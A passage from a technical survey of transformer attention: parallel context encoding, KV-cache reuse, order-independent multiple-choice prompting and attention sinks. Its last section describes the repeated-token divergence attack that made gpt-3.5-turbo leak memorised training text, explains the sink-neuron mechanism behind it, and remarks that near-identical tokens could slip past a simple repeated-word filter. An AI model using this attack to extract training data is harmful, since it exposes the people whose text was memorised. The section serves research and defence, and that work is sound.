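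*Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (Yen, Gao and Chen, 2024) introduced CEPE. Yen and colleagues gave the base model Llama-2-7B a separate encoder with 435 million parameters, which processes the context in chunks of 256 tokens, and new cross-attention layers that let Llama attend to the encoder's output. They trained only the encoder and these layers, on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, and left Llama's own weights unchanged. Although the training sequences had 8,192 tokens, perplexity stayed low at 128,000 tokens (2.2 on scientific papers), whereas unmodified Llama-2-7B exceeded 1,000 at 8,192 tokens. However, perplexity measures next-token prediction, the task that separate encoding harms least.

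For instruction-tuned models, Yen and colleagues trained the added parts to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using text without instructions. *APE* reports that this version, given many solved examples, only matched the ordinary model given one example on TriviaQA, and did worse than that on GSM8K and MMLU. It also did worse than plain parallel encoding on a summarisation task. *APE* proposes a competing method, but its results suggest that training on plain text does not teach a model to reason over separately encoded examples. *APE* tentatively attributes the failure to the lack of instruction data.

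*KV Packet*, from April 2026, trains far fewer parameters. It puts eight trained vectors before each document and eight after it, and changes nothing else. All documents share these vectors, which total 65,536 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, the model first answers from an ordinary prompt, and the vectors are then adjusted so that it gives the same next-token probabilities when it encodes the documents separately. A few hundred examples are enough to train the vectors.

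Such small adapters can specialise too narrowly. Vectors trained on short biographies raised the F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) on biography questions from 0.06 to 0.96, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 0.24 to 0.18. Training on a mixture of four datasets gave 0.95 on biography questions and 0.42 on HotpotQA. Vectors trained on 8,000-token contexts also did worse with more documents. On a recall task, they kept 91.5% of the normal score with four documents in 8,000 tokens, but 76.5% with sixteen in 32,000. Both this method and Block-Attention thus help most when a prompt resembles the training data, including in how many pieces it has.

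### Two errors in a cached chunk

Much of the recent work concerns how software that serves many users can store the keys and values of a common document once. An ordinary cache helps only when two prompts begin with the same tokens. If the software moves a stored chunk to a different position in another prompt, the chunk's keys have the wrong positions, and its tokens have never attended to the chunks that now come before it.

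The positions are easy to correct. Under rotary encoding, moving a key by $\Delta$ positions takes one more rotation:

$$k^{(p+\Delta)} = R_\Delta \, k^{(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the old position and $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for $\Delta$ steps. Values need no correction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving*, store the keys unrotated and rotate them when the chunk's final position is known. The correction is exact for a chunk that the model encoded alone, because the distances inside the chunk stay the same. If the chunk could attend to a shared prefix, it was closer to that prefix during encoding than it is in the final context. This changed the chunk's hidden states, and rotating the keys cannot undo that.

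No such formula exists for the missing context. In the first layer, Peng and colleagues show, the output of an attention head for a token in a normal prompt is

$$o_{\text{full}} = (1-\alpha)\,o_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,o_{\text{earlier}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the token gives to earlier chunks. The first output comes from the shared prefix and the token's own chunk, the second from the earlier chunks. A cached chunk contains neither $\alpha$ nor $o_{\text{earlier}}$, and both change whenever different chunks come first. In prompts with about 30 passages, $\alpha$ averaged 0.17 to 0.24 for the second passage and 0.34 to 0.62 for the last. Later layers build on the altered hidden states, so the only way to get the exact keys and values is to run the model again.

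In *RelaxKV*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss that remains when chunks are encoded separately but given their final positions. The average score of Qwen3-14B on seven long-context tasks fell from 52.8 to 30.8. Recomputing the 15% of tokens in each layer that the question attended to most raised it to 53.1.

### Which tokens need recomputing?

*DARIC* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared stored keys and values with those from a normal run in Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen3-32B. The difference was largest at the start of each chunk, grew from one chunk to the next, and increased with the number of chunks. Recomputing the last tokens of the prompt improved next-token prediction more than recomputing the same number of tokens elsewhere.

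Their system therefore recomputes more tokens in later chunks. With ten chunks and the default average of 32 tokens per chunk, it recomputes 320 tokens in total. The first chunk has none recomputed because nothing precedes it. The second has 3, and the number rises steadily to about 55 for the tenth. The system also recomputes roughly 55 tokens at the end of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this rule on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, with the model MiniMax-M2, and on function calls with Qwen3-32B:

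| Method | SWE-bench tasks solved (%) | Function calls exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plain reuse | 44.0 | 71.3 |
| Equal number of initial tokens per chunk | 56.4 | 77.2 |
| DARIC | 68.4 | 86.4 |

On SWE-bench, the time to the first token fell from 2.9 to 1.4 seconds. In tests on several datasets and models, leaving the initial tokens of the chunks out of the recomputation reduced performance the most. These tokens form duplicate attention sinks, so recomputing them may repair the attention structure as well as supply missing context.

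The prompts in the table had only a few chunks of different kinds, such as a system prompt, tool descriptions and a request. Recomputing scattered tokens works less well when the context contains dozens of similar passages. In November 2026 Peng and colleagues compared several published ways of choosing tokens, recomputing up to 5% of the context. They measured retention, the share of answers that survive among questions that need the context. On NQ-Open, the method that had done best in preliminary tests restored retention to only 16–28%, depending on the model. Recomputing the whole passage containing the answer, about 3% of the context, restored it to 36–59%. This worked better than recomputing scattered tokens in all nine combinations of model and dataset for factual questions and programming documentation. On long conversations it brought no significant gain for models of 7 to 8 billion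 parameters.

In practice, the passage that holds the answer is not known in advance, and attention from the question's tokens rarely identifies it. A separate search model found it in 36–64% of cases. The software can then move the passage that the search model ranked first to just before the question and recompute it there, where its tokens can attend to every other passage. Retention was 7 to 18 percentage points higher with this method than with recomputing the same passage in its original place.

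Another result casts doubt on choosing what to repair by its distance from a normal run, as DARIC does. Peng and colleagues gave the passage containing the answer its exact keys and values from a normal run and left the other passages as stored. This scored 13 to 38 points lower than recomputing the passage against the imperfect cache, even though the recomputed values were still far from normal. Fitting the surrounding cache apparently matters more than matching a normal run.

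Repairing a few of the competing passages achieves almost nothing. In a simple model by Peng and colleagues, each competing passage adds a weight $w_j$ to the odds of losing the answer. With $r$ for retention and $c_0$ for the odds that remain when all of them have their normal keys and values,

$$\frac{1-r}{r} = c_0 + \sum_j w_j$$

where the sum runs over the competing passages still in their stored form. For Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open, retention is 15% without repair and 71% with all the competing passages restored. The odds of failure are then 5.67 and 0.41, so each of 29 passages adds about 0.18. Restoring one lowers the odds to 5.49, which raises retention by less than half a point. Restoring 16 should give 27%, where a straight line would predict 46%. The measured value was 32%.

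### How much of the loss is missing information?

Unfamiliar structure and missing information predict different things. If the structure is at fault, training or a change to the attention weights should restore performance while the documents remain hidden from one another. Missing information should come back only when they can attend to one another. *KV Packet* separates the two on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

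| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Documents encoded separately | 0.215 |
| Separate, with trained vectors | 0.423 |
| Trained vectors and normal attention between documents | 0.443 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.460 |

The vectors recover 85% of the loss. Attention between the documents recovers another 8%, and the remaining 7% comes from having the vectors in the prompt. Attention between the documents adds little even though each question draws on two of them, because the question and answer tokens can attend to both, which is often enough to connect them. The result for Block-Attention is consistent with this, with a gap of 1.3 points left after training.

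The 85% may not carry over to other tasks. On MuSiQue, where questions link facts from several documents, Llama-3.2-3B with trained vectors kept 57% of its normal score when it encoded each document separately, and 89% when it encoded up to four neighbouring documents together. Grouping restores some of the attention between documents, but it also leaves fewer separately encoded pieces to combine. A control suggests that having fewer pieces matters more. On questions that asked only about the last fact in the chain, grouping raised the share of the normal score from 70% to 92%. That is a gain of 22 points, compared with 32 on the linked questions, so perhaps a third of the improvement on linked questions came from attention between documents.

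Errors caused by similar passages are harder to explain. When Peng and colleagues filled the NQ-Open prompts with unrelated prose, the Block-Attention model lost 23% of its answers, against 61% for its counterpart without block training. The block-trained model lost a further 40 points when the other passages were similar to the one with the answer, compared with unrelated passages of the same kind. Training had removed much of the general damage but not this confusion. The model did not lack the fact it needed, because the answer was in a single passage. It may have lacked the comparison between passages that a normal run stores in their keys and values, or it may only have needed training with 30 passages instead of ten, which nobody has yet tried.

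When a handful of documents can each be understood alone, unfamiliar structure probably causes more than four-fifths of the performance lost by encoding them separately. A shared prefix or modest training can remove most of that loss. The share caused by unfamiliar structure is unknown for dozens of similar passages. If one document depends on another for its meaning, the model must either work out the link while answering or process the two together.

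## Do models still answer well when the order of the options is removed?

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question affects a model's answer, even though the options are short and the model can usually understand each one without the others. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two instruction-tuned models on five sets of questions with 2 to 20 options. A single shuffle of the options changed 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's. When the options moved but kept their letters, the shares were 22.7% and 12.0%, so the letters in front of the options are not the main cause.

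An unlucky order can lower accuracy much more than a typical one. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) fine-tuned the base model Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The model answered 55.20% of the questions correctly on average across all orders of the options, but it got only 23.72% right in every order. The order of solved examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the worst order of the examples for Llama-3-8B. The worst order cut the score to half the average or less for over 50% of the test items in one task and over 80% in another.

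Training on shuffled options reduces a model's dependence on their order but doesn't eliminate it. After three passes through such data, shuffling the options once still changed about 6% of the answers from the two models that Teng and colleagues tested. Running the model on every possible order and taking a vote removes the dependence, but this takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five.

### How Set-Based Prompting works

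Set-Based Prompting (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024, *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*) removes the order of the options in a single run, without changing the model's weights. As in parallel encoding, the options all start at the same position and cannot attend to one another.

Their example is "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", with one token per word. "Aptly quick" and "light reddy brown" represent two options. Both start at position 2, and "fox" takes the first position after the longer one. A 1 in the table means the token in that row can attend to the token in that column.

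| Token | Position | the | aptly | quick | light | reddy | brown | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aptly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quick | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reddy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brown | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fox | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

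In an ordinary prompt, the positions would run from 1 to 7, and every cell on or below the diagonal would hold a 1. Set-Based Prompting changes six of those 1s to 0, so "light", "reddy" and "brown" can no longer attend to "aptly" and "quick". If the two options swap places, the row of positions becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 5, but each word keeps its position and can attend to the same words as before.

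In general, let $p_i$ be the position of token $i$ and $s_i$ the option it belongs to, with $s_i = \varnothing$ for tokens outside the options. Token $i$ can attend to token $j$ if

$$p_j \le p_i \quad \text{and} \quad (s_i = s_j \ \text{ or } \ s_i = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ s_j = \varnothing).$$

The theorem of McIlroy-Young and colleagues states that, with this mask $M$, any reordering $\tau$ of the options in a sequence $X$ leaves the attention output of every token $x_i$ unchanged:

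$$\text{Attn}(x_i, X, M) = \text{Attn}(x_i, \tau(X), M)$$

The proof uses the fact that an attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which does not depend on the order of its terms. The order of the options can therefore affect the output only through the positions or the mask. Positions restart in each option, so moving an option does not change them. The mask depends on whether two tokens belong to the same option, but not on where that option appears. A token before the options attends to none of them, a token inside an option attends to the earlier text and its own option, and a token after the options attends to everything before it. In each case the sum has the same terms after reordering, so the first layer gives every token the same hidden state in either order. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the final next-token probabilities are also the same.

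The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round intermediate sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. Egressy and Stühmer ran their own order-independent model at 32-bit precision to get fully consistent answers.

The prompt must not reveal the order either. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put each option in quotation marks instead of giving it a letter or number, which slightly lowers accuracy even in ordinary prompts. Some options, such as "all of the above", depend on the order of the others. Kinder, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Overload*, dropped 6.5% of MMLU questions for reasons of this kind. *RoToR* (2025) proposes switching between the original model and an order-independent one, depending on their confidence.

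### Which tokens see something new

A mask that compared only positions would also be independent of order, but it would make the input less like the training inputs, which have only one token at each position. With three options starting at position 2, the first token of each would attend to three tokens at position 2, including itself.

Because of the second condition in the mask, each token inside an option attends to the same tokens and positions as it would if its option were the only one. "Light", for example, attends to "the" at position 1 and to itself at position 2. Only the tokens after the options attend to an arrangement of positions that never occurs in training. "Fox" attends to two tokens at position 2 and two at position 3, and it is two positions after "quick", even though "quick" is the last word of its option. In a real prompt, these later tokens include the ones that produce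 the answer.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also changed the mask and the positions separately, comparing the normal order of the options with the reverse on 20 MMLU subjects. Changing only the mask narrowed the gap between the two orders much more than changing only the positions, though the effect varied by model. This makes sense because an ordinary causal mask lets later options attend to earlier ones, which conveys order by itself. When Egressy and Stühmer removed all position information from Gemma 2B but kept the causal mask, the fine-tuned model still depended on order. It averaged 35.70% accuracy on ARC-Challenge but answered 14.76% of the questions correctly in every order.

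### Accuracy in base and instruction-tuned models

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b and Llama-3-8B), as well as the base model GPT-2 and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. None was trained on the new format. The questions came from MMLU and from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. For comparison, each model also answered ordinary prompts with the options in normal and reversed order. This gave a range of accuracy for each model, from the share of questions it got right in both orders to the share it got right in at least one.

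On CommonsenseQA, Set-Based Prompting stayed within this range for every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results on MMLU were similar. However, the range is so wide that a method can lose a lot of accuracy and still fall inside it. A program that guessed at random among four options, independently for each order, would be right in both orders 6% of the time and in at least one order 44% of the time.

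A stricter test used all 24 possible orders of the answer options on individual MMLU subjects. In abstract algebra, every Llama 2 model's accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell within the range of its accuracies across the 24 orders. In anatomy, some models scored lower with Set-Based Prompting than with any of the 24 orders.

The clearest difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version appeared in Llama 3 on MMLU. With ordinary prompts, the instruction-tuned model answered correctly in at least one order of the options significantly more often than the base model. With Set-Based Prompting, it lost almost all of this advantage but did not fall below the base model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues published the accuracies only as bar charts, so the exact size of the loss is unknown, and Llama 3 is the only pair they single out. They also noticed that instruction-tuned models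 became wordier and more like base models under Set-Based Prompting.

Their explanation is that the new structure takes the input outside what fine-tuning covered, while the base model's more general abilities still work. They also suggest that performance suffers because the model does less computation and the later options lack information about the earlier ones. Both changes apply equally to a base model and its tuned version, so a difference between the two suggests that the unfamiliar structure is responsible. This inference is plausible but not certain, because instruction tuning may have taught the model to compare options as it reads them. Removing information about the earlier options would then harm the tuned version more.

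Later tests on instruction-tuned models found larger losses. Kinder and colleagues applied the same two changes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-2-7b-chat and Falcon-7b-instruct, and accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 10%. In tests by Teng and colleagues, Set-Based Prompting averaged 48.1% with Gemma 4 12B and 50.9% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 75.9% and 66.2% for ordinary prompts without training, apparently on the same five sets. Scores with Set-Based Prompting were especially low, at 25.3% and 29.0%, for sorting bank customers' messages into 20 categories. The number of options may partly explain this, since twenty options put up to twenty tokens at one position, and accuracy under parallel encoding also falls as the number of pieces grows. But the sets differ in other ways, and Qwen3-8B scored 58.7% on another task with 20 options.

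### Fine-tuning on questions without an order

If the loss comes from an unfamiliar format, training on that format should reduce it. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) tested this by fine-tuning the base model Llama-2-7b and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-2-7b-chat, on 12,147 MMLU questions in the set format. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the same questions in the ordinary format.

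They also compared two training objectives. Cross-entropy raises the probability of the right answer and ignores the wrong ones. The contrastive loss instead requires the right answer to lead by a margin:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (p - \max(n_1, \dots, n_k))\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer, $n_1$ to $n_k$ are the same averages for the wrong answers, and the margin $m$ is 1. Suppose $p$ is −0.5 and the highest average for a wrong answer is −1.0. The model chooses correctly, and the cross-entropy and contrastive losses are both 0.5. If the wrong answer's average rises to −0.4, the model chooses that answer instead. Cross-entropy is still 0.5, but the contrastive loss rises to 1.1.

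Accuracy in the set format depended heavily on the training objective. Cross-entropy training lowered it, while contrastive training raised it. Contrastive training also helped more when done in the set format than in the ordinary format. The gains carried over to CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data. After fine-tuning, both models' accuracy on CommonsenseQA in the set format was well above the share of questions they had previously answered correctly in at least one of two option orders.

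This last comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the earlier score comes from models with no extra training on multiple-choice questions. The control shows that training in the set format helps a model answer in that format, but not that a model trained and tested this way does better than one trained and tested on ordinary prompts.

To check for side effects, Brown and McIlroy measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

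| Model | Before | After training in set format | After training in ordinary format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

The base model hardly changed. The chat model moved 38% of the way towards the base model's original perplexity, and Brown and McIlroy suggest that the training may have undone part of the instruction tuning. Ordinary questions produced about 70% of this shift, so the set format can account for only a small part of it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also a weak measure of how well a model still follows instructions.

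The improvement did not extend to summaries. Brown and McIlroy gave Llama-2-7b-chat 20-sentence excerpts from company reports, each divided into four groups of sentences that could not attend to one another. The summaries were clearly worse than with ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not help. In the published example, the summary from the model without fine-tuning drew on only one of the four groups, and the model then generated a question about the summary and an answer to it. Part of the loss probably comes from missing context, since sentences in a report depend on earlier ones.

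### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM changes the model further and relies on training to adapt it. It also restarts the positions in each option and hides the options from one another, but it drops the causal mask for the prompt. The question's tokens can therefore attend to the options, and each option can attend to the whole question, including any text that follows the options. This lets information pass between options through the question, in a way that does not depend on their order.

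The options must still be hidden from each other. Suppose one prompt contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". Both have the same words at the same positions, so if every token could attend to every other, the model could not match each adjective to its city.

The researchers first trained each model on about 10,000 instruction-following examples and then on the benchmark itself. They gave unmodified versions of the models the same training. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracies were:

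| Model | Ordinary, average over orders (%) | Ordinary, right in every order (%) | Ordinary, vote over orders (%) | Set-LLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.89 | 68.47 | 78.71 | 80.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.45 | 79.12 | 85.75 | 84.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.50 | 64.21 | 75.51 | 76.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.32 | 74.94 | 81.57 | 83.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.96 | 77.89 | 84.11 | 85.34 |

The tests on this benchmark covered 24 of the 120 possible orders. Across four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the average of ordinary prompting in 18 of 20 cases. The method worked with both the Gemma models, which started as base models, and the Llama models, which started as instruction-tuned ones. Because the two groups come from different families, the table can't show whether instruction tuning made the adaptation easier or harder.

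Set-LLM did less well when Teng and colleagues rebuilt it and trained it on a mixture of tasks. It averaged 75.5% with Gemma 4 12B and 72.1% with Qwen3-8B, against 80.4% and 77.9% for ordinary prompts after the same training. On the two 20-option tasks, which were in the training data, it stayed within about two points of ordinary prompts. On a benchmark outside the training data, it scored 68.7% and 65.5%, against 84.9% and 77.9% for ordinary prompts. Set-LLM lets prompt tokens attend in both directions, which changes the computation in every layer, and brief fine-tuning may compensate for this only on familiar tasks.

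The paper's own method, Prism-1, avoids the unfamiliar structure. It processes the question with each option separately, in the model's normal left-to-right way, so no token attends to more than one option. It then judges each option by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". After training, Prism-1 scored 79.5% with Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as ordinary prompting. An untrained version, which repeats the question after every option, reached 69.9% and 63.3%, far above Set-Based Prompting. The comparison with Set-Based Prompting is not exact, because Prism-1 also changes how the model gives its answer. Still, both methods hide the options from one another, and only Set-Based Prompting makes the model read several options at the same position. In these two models, most of the drop in score under Set-Based Prompting therefore seems to come from these shared positions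 and not from the model's inability to compare options.

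## Why does a long run of one repeated token derail a model?

A long run of one repeated token can make a chatbot abandon its task, even though every token is familiar and the structure is ordinary, unlike that of the inputs in the last three sections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported this for gpt-3.5-turbo, an instruction-tuned model behind ChatGPT at the time, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When they prompted it to keep repeating a word, it did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part matched web pages and books word for word. For $200 in fees, they collected over 10,000 distinct passages, each with at least 50 tokens in a row that also appeared in nine terabytes of public training data. No other production model they tested leaked data in this way.

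Only words that form a single token caused the failure. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format, whose next-token probabilities are available. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats.

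Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token resets the model much as a document boundary does. Developers usually join many documents into one training sequence, with a special token at each boundary, so a model learns to ignore whatever came before that token. In LLaMA-7B, a base model that also stops repeating but did not leak training data, the last-layer queries of the repeated tokens grew more and more similar to the query of the start token, which did not happen with ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues could not say why repetition would have this effect.

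### How a model recognises its first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) traces the effect to the circuit that creates the attention sink. Rotary encoding conveys only distances between tokens, so it doesn't directly mark which token is first. In Llama-2-7B, the first attention layer identifies the first token using the causal mask. Each token's query and key are nearly at right angles in this layer, so a token attends mostly to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, which makes its hidden state so distinct that a single neuron (one unit of a feed-forward network) can separate first tokens from all others.

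In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this mark and add very large numbers to the first token's hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how the feed-forward network does this in Llama and Qwen models. In a few coordinates its output is approximately

$$\lambda \,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token that lies three times as far along $s$ as another receives nine times the output. Ordinary tokens point elsewhere and receive little.

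The enlarged hidden state attracts attention because it gives the first token a key that, as Gu and colleagues found, points in much the same direction as most queries. Before attention, a normalisation step rescales each hidden state to a standard length, which nearly erases the differences between words whose hidden states share one very large component. For example, (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −4, 1) both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0) times a constant. The first token therefore enters the later layers as almost the same vector whatever word it is, and training can give that vector a key that suits most queries. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) confirmed that the enlarged start token and the sink also appear together in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

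### Why repeated tokens look like first tokens

An attention head outputs an average of value vectors. If a token and everything before it are identical, all these values are the same vector $v$, and the weights make no difference:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j = v \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = v$$

In a sequence made only of one repeated token, attention averages identical value vectors, so every copy gets the same attention output as a first token, which can only attend to itself. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so all copies leave the first layer with the same hidden state, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Gu and colleagues used this argument to prove that every copy has exactly the hidden state of a first token at every layer.

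The proof covers rotary encoding because rotary encoding leaves the value vectors unrotated, but it does not cover GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the hidden states. On repeated tokens, 62% of GPT2-XL's heads still had an attention sink on the first token. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the sink moved to the fifth token.

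Real prompts have something in front of the run, such as a start token and an instruction. Yona and colleagues proved that this matters less and less as the run grows. Let $S_n$ be a sequence of $k$ prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$. If $T(S_n)$ is the hidden state of the last copy and $T(x)$ that of $x$ on its own, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \lVert T(S_n) - T(x) \rVert = 0.$$

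In a single attention layer, the two outputs differ only because of the attention $a_j$ that the last copy still gives to the prefix:

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{j \le k} a_j (v_j - v) \Bigr\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2 r k\, e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, and $\delta$ limits how far apart the attention logits can be. Each prefix token may have a higher logit than a copy of $x$, but only by a bounded amount, while the number of copies can grow without limit.

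Suppose the prefix has five tokens, each with a logit 2 higher than that of a copy. Each prefix token then gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as a copy, so the prefix's share of attention after $n$ copies is about $37/(37+n)$. This share is 27% after 100 copies, 3.6% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000.

The theorem does not give the number of repeats a given model can tolerate. A single start token with a logit 8 higher than the copies would keep 75% of the attention after 1,000 repeats and 23% after 10,000. But sinks are usually weaker in the early layers, and models mark first tokens in the first layer, where a long run can overwhelm the prefix more easily. Yona and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by putting a short prefix before runs of up to 500 copies of a token. The output of the first attention layer moved visibly towards the output for that token alone.

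The circuit then processes the copies as first tokens. After the layer with the sink neurons, the length of their hidden states rose with the number of repeats until it was similar to that of the start token. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these neurons to zero, the hidden states of both the start token and the repeated tokens shrank sharply. This is good causal evidence that the same few neurons enlarge both. The number of repeats needed to create a sink varied widely:

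| Model | Type | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | base | 450 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | base | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 2 |

All four models have sink neurons in an early layer, but Yona and colleagues found the particular behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama-2. Even in Llama-2, some words never became sinks at any number of repeats they tested. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a copy will eventually resemble the same token standing alone. That may take more repeats than they tried.

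The mechanism may explain why repeating a word of several tokens is safe. A run of a two-token word alternates between two different values, so each position receives a mixture that no first token would have. However, exact repetition isn't necessary. In Llama-2-7B, different heads do the marking for different groups of tokens, and similar but not identical tokens from one group can trigger the same circuit. A filter that checks only for repeated words would therefore miss some of these inputs. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such inputs derail a model.

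### Where the first token's sink goes

Yona and colleagues report that repeated tokens become attention sinks. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that no head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B had a sink when the input was a run of 64 identical tokens.

This happens because the measure counts a head only if the *first* token gets more than 30% of the attention on average. In a run of identical tokens, all hidden states are the same, so nothing distinguishes the first. If each token split its attention equally among itself and its predecessors, the first of 64 tokens would get an average of 7.4%. Every token has the hidden state of a sink, and together they share the attention that one sink would normally receive.

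In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in five base models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B. When the input was 64 identical tokens with no start token, the measured sink on the first token was zero in all five models, but the hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B were very large at every position. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

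Kiya and colleagues then put one different token in the first, second or third position. The sink on the first token returned in 68–80% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 69–80% in Llama-3.2-3B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B. Tokens after the different one receive a mixture of two values, so their hidden states stay at a normal size and no longer draw attention away from the first token. One different token was enough to restore the sink in a run of about 60 copies. The runs in the table above are many times longer, long enough to dilute the effect of a whole prefix.

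The same group also created a sink in ordinary text, without any repetition, by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B. Restricting the token's attention in only three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while restricting it in middle or late layers made almost no difference. Changing the first token's position encoding barely weakened its sink in any model. The same mechanism probably produces the duplicated sinks seen in parallel encoding.

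Mistral-7B-v0.3 responded much more weakly, with a rise from 4% to 15%. Its sinks seem to depend more on the start token itself than on the first position in the sequence. With a start token, 98% of its heads had a sink on the first token, compared with only 3% without one. Repeated tokens should be less likely to derail such a model, because a copy that resembles a first token still does not resemble a start token. But Yona and colleagues found enlarged copies in an earlier, instruction-tuned Mistral, so this protection is at best partial. Pythia-1B responded clearly to forced self-attention (from 0% to 47%) but hardly at all to the odd-token test, and Kiya and colleagues leave the reason open.

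### How extra sinks disturb the answer

In 2025, Barbero and colleagues showed how a sink lets a head do nothing, using a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it and reads a large value vector. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector, and changes almost nothing. If sinks serve to limit mixing, bigger models should need stronger ones, because they have more layers in which information can mix. Sinks are indeed stronger in the bigger Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that give the start token over 80% of their attention is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

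Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a simple task requires such a default. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the start token whenever there is no trigger. A model whose attention weights need not add up to one can solve it without a sink. But language modelling as a whole does not seem to require sinks. Sun and colleagues trained models with either the sinks or the enlarged hidden states suppressed, and the models predicted text as well as before.

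In a model that relies on sinks, a long run of one token can draw attention away from the earlier instruction. Because sinks tend to have small value vectors, the attention heads get little information from the copies. The last copy's hidden state also becomes almost the same as that of a lone word at the start of a text, so the model should continue as if a new document had just begun with that word. This fits the reset that Nasr and colleagues suspected and would explain why the new text is unrelated to the request. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes.

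The memorised passages are harder to explain, because a model that starts a new document would not necessarily recite an old one. Yona and colleagues say the mechanism of the leak remains unclear. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, a base model with public training data. After a run of repeats, it wrote a passage about 3D printing. The passage resembles a web page in that data but does not copy it, so it is weak evidence of a leak. The link to gpt-3.5-turbo is indirect, because outsiders cannot examine that model's hidden states.

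### A correction and its side effects

The circuit is small enough to edit. Yona and colleagues record a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and copy that value to every later token, including those the model generates. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one through that neuron. They illustrate the effect on repetition with two examples from LLaMA-7B but give no success rates.

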